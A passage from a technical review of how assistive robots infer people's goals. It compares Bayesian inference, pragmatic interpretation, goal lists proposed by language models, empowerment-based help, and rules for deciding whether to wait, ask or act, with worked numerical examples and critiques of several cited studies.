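The table probably also overstates the new method's accuracy, because the simulated players used the same planner and settings that the method assumes. A small test on real people is a better guide for robot builders. Five volunteers solved mazes and block puzzles, and after three quarters of their actions, the goal the method rated most likely was correct in 79 percent of the mazes and 73 percent of the puzzles. That is far better than chance, but three quarters of the way through a task is late for a robot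 to start helping.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also asked people to judge the player's goal in ten maze paths, six of which involved mistakes or failure. The new method's probabilities had a correlation of 0.89 with the average human judgement, compared with 0.51 for a noisily rational model, which treats mistakes as random slips in carrying out a perfect plan. This model overestimated the chance that the player would walk back to a key by accident. The human judgements came from very few people, eight according to the main text and five according to the supplement.

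### People who act on false beliefs

Ramírez and Geffner assume that the person and the observer both know the true state of the room at the start. This assumption often fails in a shared kitchen, sometimes because the robot has moved things. Suppose the mugs are usually in the left cupboard and the bowls in the right one, but this morning the robot unloaded the dishwasher and swapped them. A woman who wants tea comes in and opens the left cupboard.

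A robot that plans from the true state of the kitchen would conclude that she wants a bowl, presumably for soup, even though she opened the cupboard because she wanted tea. If, as with the kettle, opening the right cupboard for a goal has a likelihood of 0.88 and opening the wrong one 0.18, the probability the robot gives to her wanting tea falls from 0.50 to 0.17.

To avoid this, the robot can consider what she might believe as well as what she might want, and predict her actions from the kitchen as she believes it to be. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.7 to her not knowing about the swap. If she wants tea, the probability that she opens the left cupboard is 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.18, or 0.67. If she wants soup, it is 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.88, or 0.39. When she opens the left cupboard, the robot's probability that she wants tea rises to 0.63.

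The accuracy of this calculation depends on the 0.7. A robot with a camera can choose a reasonable value by recording whether she was in the room when it moved the mugs. It also has to update its estimate of her beliefs as she acts. Once she opens the cupboard, she can see the bowls. If she then takes one, that is good evidence that she wants soup, and if she closes the door and tries the other cupboard, that is good evidence that she wants tea.

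Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a series of psychological models that infer goals and beliefs together and whose predictions closely match people's inferences. The simulated person in their own model starts each burst of planning from the true state of the maze, so the program can explain a wrong turn only as poor planning, not as ignorance.

Inferring beliefs as well as goals multiplies the computation. With three goals and two possible arrangements of the cupboards, Ramírez and Geffner's method needs 12 planner runs per update instead of six. If each of ten objects might be in its old place or its new one, there are 1,024 arrangements, so a designer would have to consider only objects that moved while the person was away. Limiting the possible beliefs also helps because almost any action makes sense for almost any goal if the person is sufficiently misinformed, so a program that attributes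 false beliefs to people too readily will learn very little from what they do.

### People who act so as to be understood

In all the methods above, the person acts as if no one were watching. But someone who knows that a robot is trying to infer her goal might help it, for instance by picking up the most distinctive ingredient first. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) calls this acting pedagogically. A robot interprets her actions pragmatically if it expects this and reads them as meant to inform, and literally if it reads them only as steps towards her goal. The paper treats the collaboration as an assistance game, in which both partners want the same result but only the person knows what it is.

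Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, use a small building task to show how much the interpretation can matter. A person and a robot take turns placing four blocks. The person puts down the first block and the robot puts the second on top of it. The person then wants either a low shape, with both remaining blocks at the side, or a tall shape, with one at the side and one on top, placed in either order.

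The person places her block at the side. A literal robot reasons that someone who wanted the low shape would certainly do this, and that someone who wanted the tall shape would do it half the time. If its prior for the low shape is b, its posterior is 2b ÷ (1 + b). With a prior of 0.2, the posterior is 0.33, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes the tall shape. If she had placed her block on top, the robot would have put its own at the side, also completing the tall shape. Whenever the prior for the low shape is below one third, she can't get the low shape built, wherever she places her block. Assuming she is more rational doesn't help, because the formula already describes a perfectly rational person.

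A pragmatic robot reasons two stages further. It models a person who predicts how a literal robot, one that occasionally picks the worse move, would respond to each of her actions. If she wanted the tall shape, she would put her block on top, because that would make the literal robot certain of her goal. If she wanted the low shape, she would put it at the side. The pragmatic robot therefore takes a block at the side to mean the low shape, whatever its prior was, and builds it. Lazarski and Fisac call such a robot corrigible, meaning that the person can correct its initial belief through her actions.

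The inference is certain only if the person is perfectly rational. With a prior of 0.2 and the imagined literal robot's rationality parameter set to 1, their equations give the low shape a posterior of 0.31 if the person's β is 1, which is no better than the literal reading. The posterior rises to 0.53 at β = 3 and 0.95 at β = 10.

It also depends on the person actually trying to inform the robot. If she wants the tall shape and gives the robot no thought, she will place her block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot will then build the wrong shape. With a prior of 0.2 for the low shape, and assuming that the prior is accurate and nobody makes careless errors, the team builds the right shape this often:

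| | Person ignores the robot | Person acts to inform the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |
| Pragmatic robot | 60% | 100% |

Lazarski and Fisac mention earlier work that raised this objection. They answer that a pragmatic robot responds more readily to what people do, and so gives them more control over the result, even if its model of them is inaccurate. This is a good argument when people use the robot every day and can learn how it interprets them, but a weaker one when the user is a visitor, who will find that the robot draws conclusions from too little evidence.

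The main theorem covers tasks that Lazarski and Fisac call action-separable, where each goal has actions that signal it, no action signals two goals, and the person can signal without doing worse at the task. A single round of the reasoning above then produces the best possible strategy for both partners. The block task qualifies because someone who wants the tall shape loses nothing by starting at the top. Many kitchen tasks won't qualify. Soup and pasta, for example, both need the pan of water first, and starting with a more distinctive ingredient may mean an extra trip across the room. The program checks whether the conditions hold and reports when they don't.

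When they do, the method needs little computation. The amount grows in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions open to each partner. Lazarski and Fisac describe exact solutions of assistance games in general as too slow to calculate while the robot is working. In a longer task, the program also needs the future value of each pair of actions, which requires planning for every goal. Lazarski and Fisac checked their results by calculating the robot's beliefs in the block task, and report no trials with people.

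*Pragmatic Reasoning in Design* (Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that people reason this way. In the study, 60 people placed identical-looking keys on trays so that another player could work out which door each key opened. A model of someone who tries to be both informative and efficient predicted the placements with a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.32 for a model based only on efficiency. When another 50 people judged which key opened which door, the two kinds of model were much closer, at 0.95 and 0.91. These people were inferring how the doors worked rather than what someone wanted, and those who placed the keys had instructions to be helpful, so the results may not carry over to inferring the goals of someone busy making dinner.

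### From inferring the goal to helping with it

Shen, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition*, connect plan comparison to a helper program. A simulated person, the actor, must reach a goal in a building full of locked doors, using keys of matching colours. The helper can see everything except which goal the actor wants, and it can walk through walls.

The helper divides the work into subtasks, such as picking up a key or unlocking a door. It scores each subtask by how far the actor has strayed from the most efficient route to it, and each goal by how many subtasks would remain. An exponential function turns both scores into probabilities, much as in Ramírez and Geffner's formula. When a door opens or a key changes hands, the actor may switch to a new plan, so the helper keeps its current belief as the new prior and starts measuring deviations again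 from that point.

The helper chooses a subtask by calculating how many steps each one would save the actor under each goal and weighting those savings by its belief in that goal. In one example, the actor needs 17 steps to reach the red goal alone and 11 if the helper unlocks the blue door. If the helper's belief in the red goal is 0.8 and unlocking the blue door doesn't help with the other goal, unlocking it saves an expected 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 steps.

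Shen and colleagues compared this helper with four others in 500 or so buildings with two to six possible goals:

| Helper | Average steps saved | Runs in which it saved any steps |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the nearest key to the nearest door | 4.1 | 40% |
| Treats all goals as equally likely throughout | 10.1 | 45% |
| Settles on one goal after six actions | 9.9 | 58% |
| Settles on one goal when its probability passes a threshold | 12.0 | 62% |
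| Updates its belief throughout | 13.7 | 65% |

Most of the benefit came from choosing subtasks sensibly. A helper that didn't infer the goal still saved 10.1 steps, and updating the belief saved another 3.6. Settling on a goal after six actions was slightly worse on average than not inferring it, because the helper never reconsidered. With only two goals, the threshold helper did as well as the one that kept updating, since an early commitment was usually correct. Even the best helper saved no steps in about a third of the runs.

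In these results, the actor always followed the best plan, as the helper's model assumed. Shen and colleagues then made the actor choose a random action some of the time. When half its actions were random, it needed 144 steps alone, 78 with the helper that treated all goals as equally likely, and 76 with the helper that kept updating. They write that their helper did best at every level of randomness, but their own figures show the threshold helper slightly ahead, at 64 steps to 65, when 40 percent of the actions were random. They report that all the helpers took about the same time to run, so the extra inference added little running time on this task.

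## Deciding which goals the robot should consider

Bayes' rule divides probability among the goals on the robot's list and gives none to a goal that is missing. In the cup and plate example, with β at 1, suppose the person wants a kettle that isn't on the list, at (0,6), due north of where she starts. As she takes three steps north, the probability the robot gives the cup rises from 0.50 to 0.77, then 0.91, then 0.96. A step east would have brought her closer to the cup each time, so her walk fits the cup rather poorly, but it fits the plate much worse, and the robot compares only those two. If the kettle were on the list and all three goals had equal priors, the same steps would give the kettle a probability of 0.87 and the cup 0.12.

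The robot loses the warning sign when it divides by S. Before the division, the three steps have a probability of 0.025 if she wants the cup and 0.001 if she wants the plate. Someone choosing each step at random would take them with a probability of 0.016, so the cup explains them only slightly better than chance does. A designer can therefore add a candidate called "something else", for which every step is equally likely. If all three candidates start with equal probability, "something else" reaches 0.38 after the three steps and the cup reaches only 0.60. This gives the robot a reason to hesitate, although the kettle is still not among its candidates.

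### A list the designer writes

Robots usually choose from a fixed list of goals, often just the positions of all the objects within reach. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a practical necessity in earlier systems, because no program could work out which goals made sense in an unfamiliar room.

A short list of goals is fast to process, since the robot has to calculate a likelihood for every goal at every update. A designer can also check a short list. With six goals, the designer can try the robot's help for each one and test all 15 pairs that the robot might confuse. If the robot makes a mistake, the designer can replay the same movements against the same list and find the cause, which is much harder when the list changes between runs.

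A list of possible goals grows quickly. Ten objects and five actions make fifty combinations, most of them absurd. An extreme example is the block puzzles in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024), where nine to eleven lettered blocks can spell between 150 and 800 English words. For household robots, Patel and Chernova also object that somebody has to label past actions with their goals before the robot can learn from them, and that with a long list the robot may settle on one goal too late to help. A fixed list is therefore a poor choice for a home, though it is sensible for a workbench with a handful of jobs.

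### A list from the camera image

*CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) generates the list of possible goals from what the robot sees. The system helps people who steer a two-armed robot on wheels. A vision-language model, a neural network that takes images as well as text, identifies the objects in view and pairs each with actions that make sense, so it doesn't suggest putting something down when the gripper is empty. A second model then chooses the most likely pair based on recent images, on which the system has drawn an arrow to mark the gripper's path. The system makes several of these choices in parallel and announces its guess only if enough of them agree. The person accepts or refuses by pressing a key, and if they accept, the robot carries out the whole step alone.

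Thirteen people tried CASPER on three tasks of two to five steps. On average, they succeeded in 89 percent of trials and took 219 seconds, compared with 76 percent and 256 seconds when they steered without help. They did worse with two other assistance methods than with no help. One inferred the target from how close the gripper was to it, and its users succeeded 40 percent of the time. The other applied Bayes' rule to the gripper's distance from each object, much like the simpler of Jain and Argall's two programs, and its users succeeded 45 percent of the time. In a separate test on recordings, the typical error of these two methods was to infer that someone holding a jar of pasta wanted to pour it into a box of sweetener, because the gripper had moved closer to the box than to the pan.

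A sensible list of places to pour pasta would leave out a box of sweetener. Some of CASPER's advantage probably comes from excluding such options rather than from interpreting the person's movements better, but the study doesn't separate the two effects.

### A list that changes during the task

CASPER commits to one guess at a time. Fu and colleagues keep several goals under consideration and replace the list as the task proceeds. They describe their system as a particle filter, a program that reweights a limited set of hypotheses (the particles), as Sequential Inverse Plan Search does, and regularly proposes new ones. On this view, a fixed list is a particle filter that proposes its hypotheses only once. The system is for someone who steers a robot arm with a joystick, and it works like this:

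1. A program turns the camera image into a text description that gives each object's name, position and orientation.
2. A language model receives the description and a history of the goals the person has completed or rejected. Parallel calls to the model produce a batch of independent proposals, each consisting of an action and an object, such as "open (oven)".
3. The system goes through the proposals one by one and groups those that mean the same thing. After each proposal it estimates its coverage, which is 1 minus the number of goals proposed exactly once divided by the number of proposals so far. It stops when coverage reaches 0.95 and drops the goals that came up only once.
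4. Each remaining goal gets a starting probability equal to its share of the remaining proposals.
5. For each goal, the system works out how the arm should move to help. It uses a short program, called a skill, that a language model wrote earlier. If it has no skill for a goal, it assumes a straight line to the object.
6. The system compares the person's joystick command, averaged over one second, with each of these movements and updates the belief, using the cosine formula given earlier for joystick commands. No goal's probability may exceed 0.95.
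7. When the belief in one goal exceeds 0.8, the robot starts to help. The arm then follows a blend of nine parts the person's command and one part the robot's, so she can easily override it. She alone opens and closes the gripper.
8. If her command points more than 90 degrees away from the helpful movement for every listed goal, the robot stops helping and leaves her in full control. The language model receives this information before it proposes the next list.

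The robot generates proposals in the background, more slowly than the joystick updates. Once the person has opened the oven, the robot can add "put food in the oven" to its list of possible goals.

Suppose the language model first proposes throwing the mustard. Of its next 19 proposals, nine are to open the oven, six to pick up the sponge and four to pour coffee. After 20 proposals, only the mustard has come up just once, so coverage is 1 − 1/20, or 0.95, and the system stops. It drops the mustard and starts with probabilities of 0.47 for the oven, 0.32 for the sponge and 0.21 for the coffee. If the first two proposals had both been to open the oven, coverage would have been 1 − 0/2, or 1, and by the formula alone the system would have stopped with a single goal. Anyone who uses the rule should therefore also set a minimum number of proposals.

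Coverage estimates the chance that the language model's next proposal would repeat an earlier one, not the chance that the person's goal is on the list. If the model never proposes watering the plants, coverage will still reach 0.95, and it will do so sooner if the model proposes only a narrow range of goals.

The 90-degree rule can never take effect if the helpful movements for two listed goals point in exactly opposite directions, because every possible command then lies within 90 degrees of one of them. It works best when the listed goals all lie on the same side of the arm. On a crowded table, adding a "something else" candidate would help.

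### The study by Fu and colleagues

Twelve people, with an average age of 22, used the system for various tabletop tasks. They compared it with steering the robot unaided, with CASPER and with SAPS, a 2026 system that blends the person's commands with those of a large network trained to turn images and instructions into arm movements. SAPS had an advantage over the other systems because users told it their goal aloud. All the objects carried printed markers so that object-recognition errors wouldn't affect the comparison.

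The researchers tested the systems in three scenes. For the first two, they trained SAPS on ten demonstrations of every task and gave CASPER and their own system the same library of skills. They did no such preparation for the third. A trial counted as a success if the person finished within 90 seconds.

In the prepared scenes, people succeeded more often and finished sooner with the new system than with SAPS or CASPER. The new system also inferred the goal correctly more often than CASPER. When CASPER inferred the wrong goal, people lost time overriding it until it found the right one. One participant complained that it "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal."

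In the unprepared scene, the new system began with no skills, so on the first run people had to steer the arm through the entire task. The system recorded what they did and used the recordings to write skills for later runs. By the third run, everyone succeeded, compared with about 67 percent for SAPS. But this comparison favors the new system, because people repeated the scene only with that system and so had two rounds of practice that SAPS users didn't get. It's therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from the robot's learning and how much from theirs.

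Compared with steering unaided, the new system made little difference to success or total time, but it reduced control time, the time people spent pressing buttons or moving the joystick. This helps someone whose hand tires quickly. Eleven of the 12 participants preferred the system to the alternatives, and the other preferred to steer unaided. People rated it about as intuitive as unaided steering and better than all three alternatives at inferring their goals, helping and improving over time, though only this system had repeated runs in which to improve.

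CASPER did much worse here than in its designers' study, where it beat unaided steering. The robot and tasks were different, and Fu and colleagues ran CASPER on GPT-OSS-120B while its designers had used GPT-4o, so neither result settles how good it is. More importantly for a designer, Fu and colleagues did not test their new system with a fixed list of goals. Their results support the combination of changing goals, gentle help and learned skills, but don't show how much the changing list contributes.

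SAPS users had to state their goals, but a robot can also use speech to revise its own list of possible goals. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024) describes a system in which a language model adds goals that come up in conversation and removes those it judges unlikely, undesirable or unsafe. The person can add a missing goal by mentioning it, or the robot can ask her a clarifying question.

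### Checking proposals against everything the person has done

Fu and colleagues' system gives a high starting probability to goals that the language model generates readily, and it builds each new list afresh from the model's proposals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat new goals more strictly. Their program works on the block-word puzzle described earlier, but without a list of words to choose from.

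Suppose the person puts an I on top of a stack that reads NK. The program completes the visible letters using statistics on which letters tend to follow which, and one of its proposals is "pink". Then the person puts a T on top of the P. "Pink" still completes INK, but someone who wanted to spell it would be unlikely to cover the P. The program therefore weights each proposed word by how probable the person's actions so far would be if that word were the goal. Sequential Inverse Plan Search does much the same. The weighting includes the early moves even for words the program proposes late.

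The program also divides each new word's weight by the probability of proposing it. Without this correction, a common word's frequency would count twice, once in the prior and once because the program proposes common words more often.

One hundred people played the same game, typing in guesses as they watched. The researchers measured how far the program's guesses overlapped with the people's guesses, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The program scored 0.35 with only two hypotheses in memory. A program that considered every possible word, up to 807 of them, scored 0.31, and one that proposed words without checking them against the person's plan scored 0.30 to 0.32. Two halves of the human group matched each other at 0.44, which is a fairer benchmark for these scores than 1.

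For a robot, accuracy matters more than resemblance to people. The program gave the true word an average probability of 0.15 with two hypotheses and 0.18 with ten, and fifty did no better than ten. These averages are far below the 0.8 at which Fu and colleagues' robot starts to help, though they include the early stages, when nobody could have known the word. Most of the difficulty comes from having hundreds of plausible words, and it remains even when the program considers every word.

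Proposals based on the latest visible step can mislead when that step only clears the way for another. In some of the puzzles, the person's first moves were of this kind but happened to suggest a plausible word, and both the people guessing and the two-hypothesis program tended to hold on to that word for too long. A robot could often make the same mistake in a kitchen, since someone who takes out the flour may only want the sugar behind it.

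### Ranking places to grasp

A robot can identify possible goals without being told what any of the objects are. *GUIDER* (Kenny, Contreras and colleagues, 2026) ranks the places where a robot's gripper could take hold of something. The program takes a colour image with depth, discards everything more than a metre away or within one to three centimetres of the table surface, and looks for regions that stand out and that a two-fingered gripper could grasp. It then raises the probability of the regions that the arm approaches and lowers that of the others.

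Kenny and colleagues tested GUIDER on recordings of one operator who steered a robot arm through 20 grasps while making tea, fetching medicine and packing belongings. The right region was among the candidates every time. On average, GUIDER ranked it first within 3.7 seconds, almost 50 seconds before the operator attempted the grasp. After that, the ranking was correct 96 percent of the time.

Much of the 50 seconds is due to the operator's slow pace. The operator used a speed-limited arm, watched through cameras and took between 23 and 96 seconds to attempt each grasp. The 3.7 seconds exclude the time GUIDER takes to build its list, about 4.9 seconds per scene. Updating the probabilities afterwards takes less than a millisecond. GUIDER had the most trouble with small, similar objects. In one trial with three tea bags, it ranked the right bag first at the start, but then ranked a wrong one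 first for a third of the remaining time. The robot gave no assistance in any of the trials, so they don't show whether acting on these rankings would have helped.

The method still works from a list that stays fixed while the operator approaches the object, although Kenny and colleagues call it goal-free. A place to grasp also doesn't fully specify the person's goal. If GUIDER correctly picks out the handle of a water jug, the robot can line up its gripper, but it can't determine whether the person wants to fill the cup or clear the table.

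### Predicting the next action

Patel and Chernova describe household systems that do not infer goals. These systems observe a person for weeks to learn what she usually does and when, then predict her next action and do it for her. They need no goal list and no labels. They can also act much earlier than goal inference allows. If someone makes coffee at eight every morning and takes cream and sugar, the robot can get all three ready before she enters the kitchen, when it has no movements to infer a goal from.

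These systems don't represent the goals that connect a person's actions. One might learn that the bowl goes to the table after the cereal comes out, but not that both actions are part of breakfast, so it copes badly when someone changes the order or when its own help changes the situation. Patel and Chernova's alternative, GAP, builds a list of goals from the same records. A language model reads each day's log of moved objects, groups the actions under goals such as "cereal or oatmeal breakfast", and revises or merges these goals as it reads more logs. It may leave a few ambiguous actions without a goal. GAP then learns how the person usually goes about each goal, infers the current one from their actions, and predicts which goals will come next.

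They compared GAP with three other systems, including STREAK, which made so much extra work in the earlier example. They used the same language-model user and a second simulated user that followed a script. The table gives the net share of the user's actions that each robot saved.

| Robot | Scripted user | Language-model user |
|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO (predicts actions) | 16.6% | 2.1% |
| STREAK (predicts actions) | 20.3% | −159.9% |
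| Language model alone | 19.5% | −174.5% |
| GAP (infers and predicts goals) | 30.8% | 17.7% |
| Robot that knows the user's future actions | 51.3% | 44.4% |

GAP's advantage comes both from having goals and from remembering which placements the user has undone so that it can avoid repeating them, which the competing methods can't do. The language model that writes GAP's goal list did great damage when it was used alone to choose the robot's actions, so a designer shouldn't assume that a model good at naming goals is also good at choosing actions to achieve them.

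GAP also has the main strength of action prediction, the ability to prepare for goals that the user hasn't started on. Between a quarter and a third of its actions did this. With the scripted user, 64 percent of these actions were correct, compared with 80 percent of the actions that helped with the current goal.

### Keeping the person's options open

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, argue that a robot can help without predicting what the person wants. Goal inference is hard when the possible goals are many or unknown, so their robot instead tries to increase the person's control over her surroundings. They call this control "empowerment" and define it as the mutual information between her action and what happens afterwards, which measures, in bits, how much her choice determines the result.

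Suppose a kitchen has four cupboards, two of them locked, and a person is equally likely to try any of them. Trying either locked cupboard has the same result, that nothing opens, so her empowerment is 1.5 bits. If the robot unlocks one, each of her four choices has a different result, and her empowerment rises to 2 bits. The robot has done something useful without knowing what she is looking for. But unlocking the last cupboard doesn't increase her empowerment, because "nothing opens" was already a distinct result. A robot that considers only one step ahead therefore has no reason to unlock it, even if it contains what she is looking for.

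*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes an assistant that looks further ahead. A neural network learns to predict future situations both with and without knowing the person's current action, and the assistant earns more reward the more the two predictions differ. The paper proves that greater empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum for how well people do on average, if the assistant looks far enough ahead. The proof assumes that people are noisily rational, that every situation is reachable, and that people's wishes are spread evenly over all possible situations. The last assumption is the hardest to meet, because people in a kitchen, for example, mostly want a few ordinary things. A robot that knows which ones should be able to do better.

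The paper tests the method in *Overcooked*, a computer game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained to imitate people played one cook and the assistant played the other. The scores were:

| Kitchen | Empowerment over many steps | Inferring what the cook values | Du and colleagues' method | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
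| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method performed best in all three kitchens. However, the assistant that inferred what the cook valued did no better than random actions in two of them, and only slightly better in the third. It also had to learn those values from scratch, which is harder than choosing among a few listed dishes. The results give good reason to use empowerment when goal inference has failed, but little evidence of how it compares with goal inference that works.

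The method is also not yet ready for a real kitchen. The robot learns by trial and error and must know exactly which action the person took, and the paper reports no tests with real people. A more basic problem is that people often want to give up options. In the paper's example, a couple who decide to have a child then have fewer choices of where to go on holiday. Smaller decisions, such as sealing a parcel or pouring the pasta into the sauce, also leave a person with fewer options, so a robot rewarded only for keeping her options open would have a reason to get in her way.

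## Choosing what to do while the goal is uncertain

Even when a robot assigns a probability of 0.80 to someone wanting the cup, whether it should fetch the cup also depends on how much correct help would benefit the person, how much harm wrong help would do, and what else the robot could do in the meantime. From least to most commitment, the robot can wait for more evidence, do something useful for several of the candidate goals, ask the person, blend some help into the person's own commands, or commit to the most likely goal.

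### Waiting, asking and acting

Suppose that correct help saves a person 10 seconds, wrong help delays her by 15, and asking her takes 2 and reveals her goal. If p is the probability the robot assigns to the most likely goal, acting on that goal saves an average of 10p − 15(1 − p) = 25p − 15 seconds. Waiting saves nothing, so acting is better than waiting when p is above 0.60. Asking saves 10 − 2 = 8 seconds regardless of p, so acting is better than asking only when p is above 0.92.

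Some mistakes waste much more than 15 seconds. If wrong help wastes 100 seconds, perhaps because the robot has poured soup over a salad, the two thresholds rise to 0.91 and 0.98. In general, suppose correct help saves S seconds, wrong help wastes W and a question takes q. Acting is then better than waiting when the probability that the robot has the right goal is above W ÷ (S + W), and better than asking when it is above 1 − q ÷ (S + W). A designer can estimate S, W and q from a few timed trials.

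The table adds an option, fetching the cutlery, which is assumed to save 4 seconds whether the person wants the plates or the glasses. The figures are average seconds saved.

| What the robot does | Belief 0.50 | Belief 0.70 | Belief 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fetches the cutlery | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Asks, then helps | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Backs the most likely goal, if wrong help costs 15 | −2.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |
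| Backs the most likely goal, if wrong help costs 100 | −45 | −23 | 4.5 |

Asking does so well here because the example assumes that a question always works. If one question in ten leads to a misunderstanding, and the robot then loses 15 seconds by helping with the wrong goal, asking saves only 5.5 seconds on average. Acting without asking then saves more time once the robot's belief in the most likely goal exceeds 0.82.

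Waiting scores badly in the table because the calculation leaves out what the robot sees while it waits. In the cup-and-plate example with β at 1, a person at (1,0) who is equally likely to want either object has a combined 50 percent chance of stepping north or south next. Either step would raise the robot's belief in one of the objects to 0.80. If correct help still saves 9 seconds by then, acting after such a step saves 4.2 seconds on average, so waiting for one step saves an average of 2.1 seconds. Acting immediately would lose an average of 2.5 seconds. Fetching the cutlery is better than standing still, because the robot does something useful while it gathers evidence.

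### Blending help with the person's commands

When a person steers a robot with a joystick, the robot can also help by degrees. Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, call this policy blending and show that it covers many earlier methods. The robot works out the movement that would serve the goal it has inferred and mixes it with the command:

movement = (1 − α) × person's command + α × robot's command

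The blending weight α runs from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the robot does.

Suppose the arm is at (1,0) and the person pushes due north because she wants the cup at (4,3). If α is 0.5 and the robot has inferred the cup, the arm moves between her direction and the direct line to the cup, at 92 percent of full speed. If the robot has instead inferred the plate at (4,−3), the north and south components of the two commands mostly cancel, and the arm moves mostly east at 38 percent of full speed. If α is above 0.59 in this second case, the arm moves south although she is pushing north. Averaging can also go wrong when both partners have the same goal. If she steers left around a jug and the robot steers right, the averaged command may send the arm straight into the jug.

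A designer can fix the weight α in advance, as Fu and colleagues did when they gave the robot a weight of 0.1, or make it rise with the belief p. If the savings and losses both grow in proportion to α, there is little reason to choose an intermediate weight. In the first example, the average saving would be α × (25p − 15) seconds, which is greatest at α = 1 when p is above 0.60 and at α = 0 when p is below 0.60. Intermediate weights make sense when a small amount of wrong help does disproportionately little harm, which is plausible because a person can easily push against a gentle nudge. If the harm grows with the square of α, the best weight is p ÷ (3 × (1 − p)), up to a maximum of 1. At a belief of 0.50, the best weight is 0.33, which saves 0.8 seconds on average, whereas full help would lose 2.5 seconds.

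In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) ran a user study that included wrong predictions, and concluded that the weight should depend on the robot's confidence in the user, and even on the particular user, as well as on the belief. They also point to a loop between the prediction and the user's behaviour. The help changes how the arm moves, the user reacts to that movement, and the robot treats the reaction as evidence about the user's goal.

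### Hindsight optimization

A robot that waits for one goal to stand out gives no help early in a task. Javdani and colleagues instead proposed hindsight optimization, which chooses each action by its expected remaining cost over all candidate goals.

An action's exact score is its own cost plus the expected cost of everything that follows. That expected cost depends on what the robot will observe next, how its belief will change, and what it will then do, repeated until the task ends. There are soon too many possible futures to evaluate.

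Hindsight optimization replaces this second part with something much simpler. For each goal g, the program calculates V_g, the cost of finishing from a given position if the robot knew that g was the goal. It then averages V_g over the belief the robot will have after the next observation. The robot doesn't have that belief yet, but it doesn't need it. If its model is right, the average of all the beliefs it might have after an observation, each weighted by its probability, is exactly the belief it has now. Future observations therefore drop out of the formula:

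expected cost of action a = sum over g of P(g) × [cost of a + V_g(position after a)]

The robot takes the action with the lowest expected cost, observes the person, updates P(g) and repeats the calculation.

For example, suppose a robot arm at (0,0) can move one unit, and options that leave less distance to travel are better. Each option takes the same time, so the table omits time.

| Move | Distance left if the goal is the cup | Distance left if the goal is the plate | Average at belief 0.50 in the cup | Average at belief 0.80 in the cup |
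|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Straight at the cup | 4.00 | 4.82 | 4.41 | 4.16 |
| East | 4.24 | 4.24 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

When the robot's belief that the person wants the cup is 0.50, it moves east, which brings it closer to both objects. A robot that required a belief of 0.80 before helping would still be at the start. As the belief grows, the best direction turns gradually north. At 0.80 it is 26 degrees north of east, while a direct line to the cup is 37 degrees north of east. In user tests, people reached their goals faster with this method than with one that predicts the goal first and then acts. Shen and colleagues' helper in the building of locked doors averages over the goals in the same way.

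The weakness comes from the same simplification. The formula scores every action as if the robot would know the goal immediately afterwards, so spending time to get information never looks worthwhile. Suppose a robot stands in the middle of a corridor, 10 seconds from a cup at one end and 10 seconds from a plate at the other, and gives each a probability of 0.50 of being the goal. The person is out of sight, so the robot can't learn the goal by watching. Guessing takes 10 seconds if the robot is right and 30 if it is wrong, because it then has to travel the whole corridor, for an average of 20. Asking takes 2 seconds, so asking and then going to the right end takes 12.

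Hindsight optimization correctly scores asking the question at 12 seconds. But it scores taking a one-second step in either direction, or standing still for a second, at 11, because it assumes the robot will know the goal by the end of that second. The robot would therefore never ask, however long it waited. It would also never choose an action in order to learn from the person's response. Designers who want the robot to do either have to add a rule for it or use a different method.

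### BALI: asking when the uncertainty justifies an interruption

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, present a system with an explicit rule for asking. They call it BALI, short for Bidirectional Action–Language Inference. It is for tasks such as cooking, where a person and a robot take turns and the person begins with one action and a vague wish, such as a quick Italian dinner. At each turn, BALI works like this:

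1. A language model condenses the person's wishes and actions so far into one sentence that describes the likely dish, the current stage, the ingredients in use and the sensible next steps. This keeps the robot from overreacting to a single odd action.
2. The language model lists plausible goals, and a second model scores how well each fits the person's words and actions. Goals can join or leave the list at every turn.
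3. If the uncertainty is high enough, the robot asks a question. The answer goes into the summary, the list of goals and the robot's planning.
4. The program builds a tree of possible future actions, alternating between robot and person, and a language model removes those that make no sense.
5. Every plausible goal and every stated wish gives each remaining action a score, and the program adds up the scores. "Fruit oatmeal" gives a high score to fetching oats, while "healthy" gives a higher score to fruit than to chocolate chips. The paper calls these sets of scores attractor fields, a term it takes from Jain and Argall.
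6. The robot carries out the first action of the sequence with the highest total, watches what the person does next and starts again.

A person's words and actions each make the other easier to interpret. Someone who asks for a sweet, healthy breakfast could want many things, and someone who fetches oats and fruit could be making muesli for tomorrow. If the same person does both, she probably wants oatmeal or a parfait, and the robot can find out which by asking whether she wants something warm or chilled.

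The rule for asking uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −(sum over g of P(g) × log P(g))

The robot asks a question when H > C × log n, where H measures its uncertainty about the goal, n is the number of plausible goals, and C is the penalty for interrupting. H ÷ log n ranges from 0 when the robot is certain to 1 when all the goals are equally likely, and the robot asks when this value exceeds C. C is highest just after a question and falls linearly to a minimum over a set period, so the robot doesn't ask several questions in a row.

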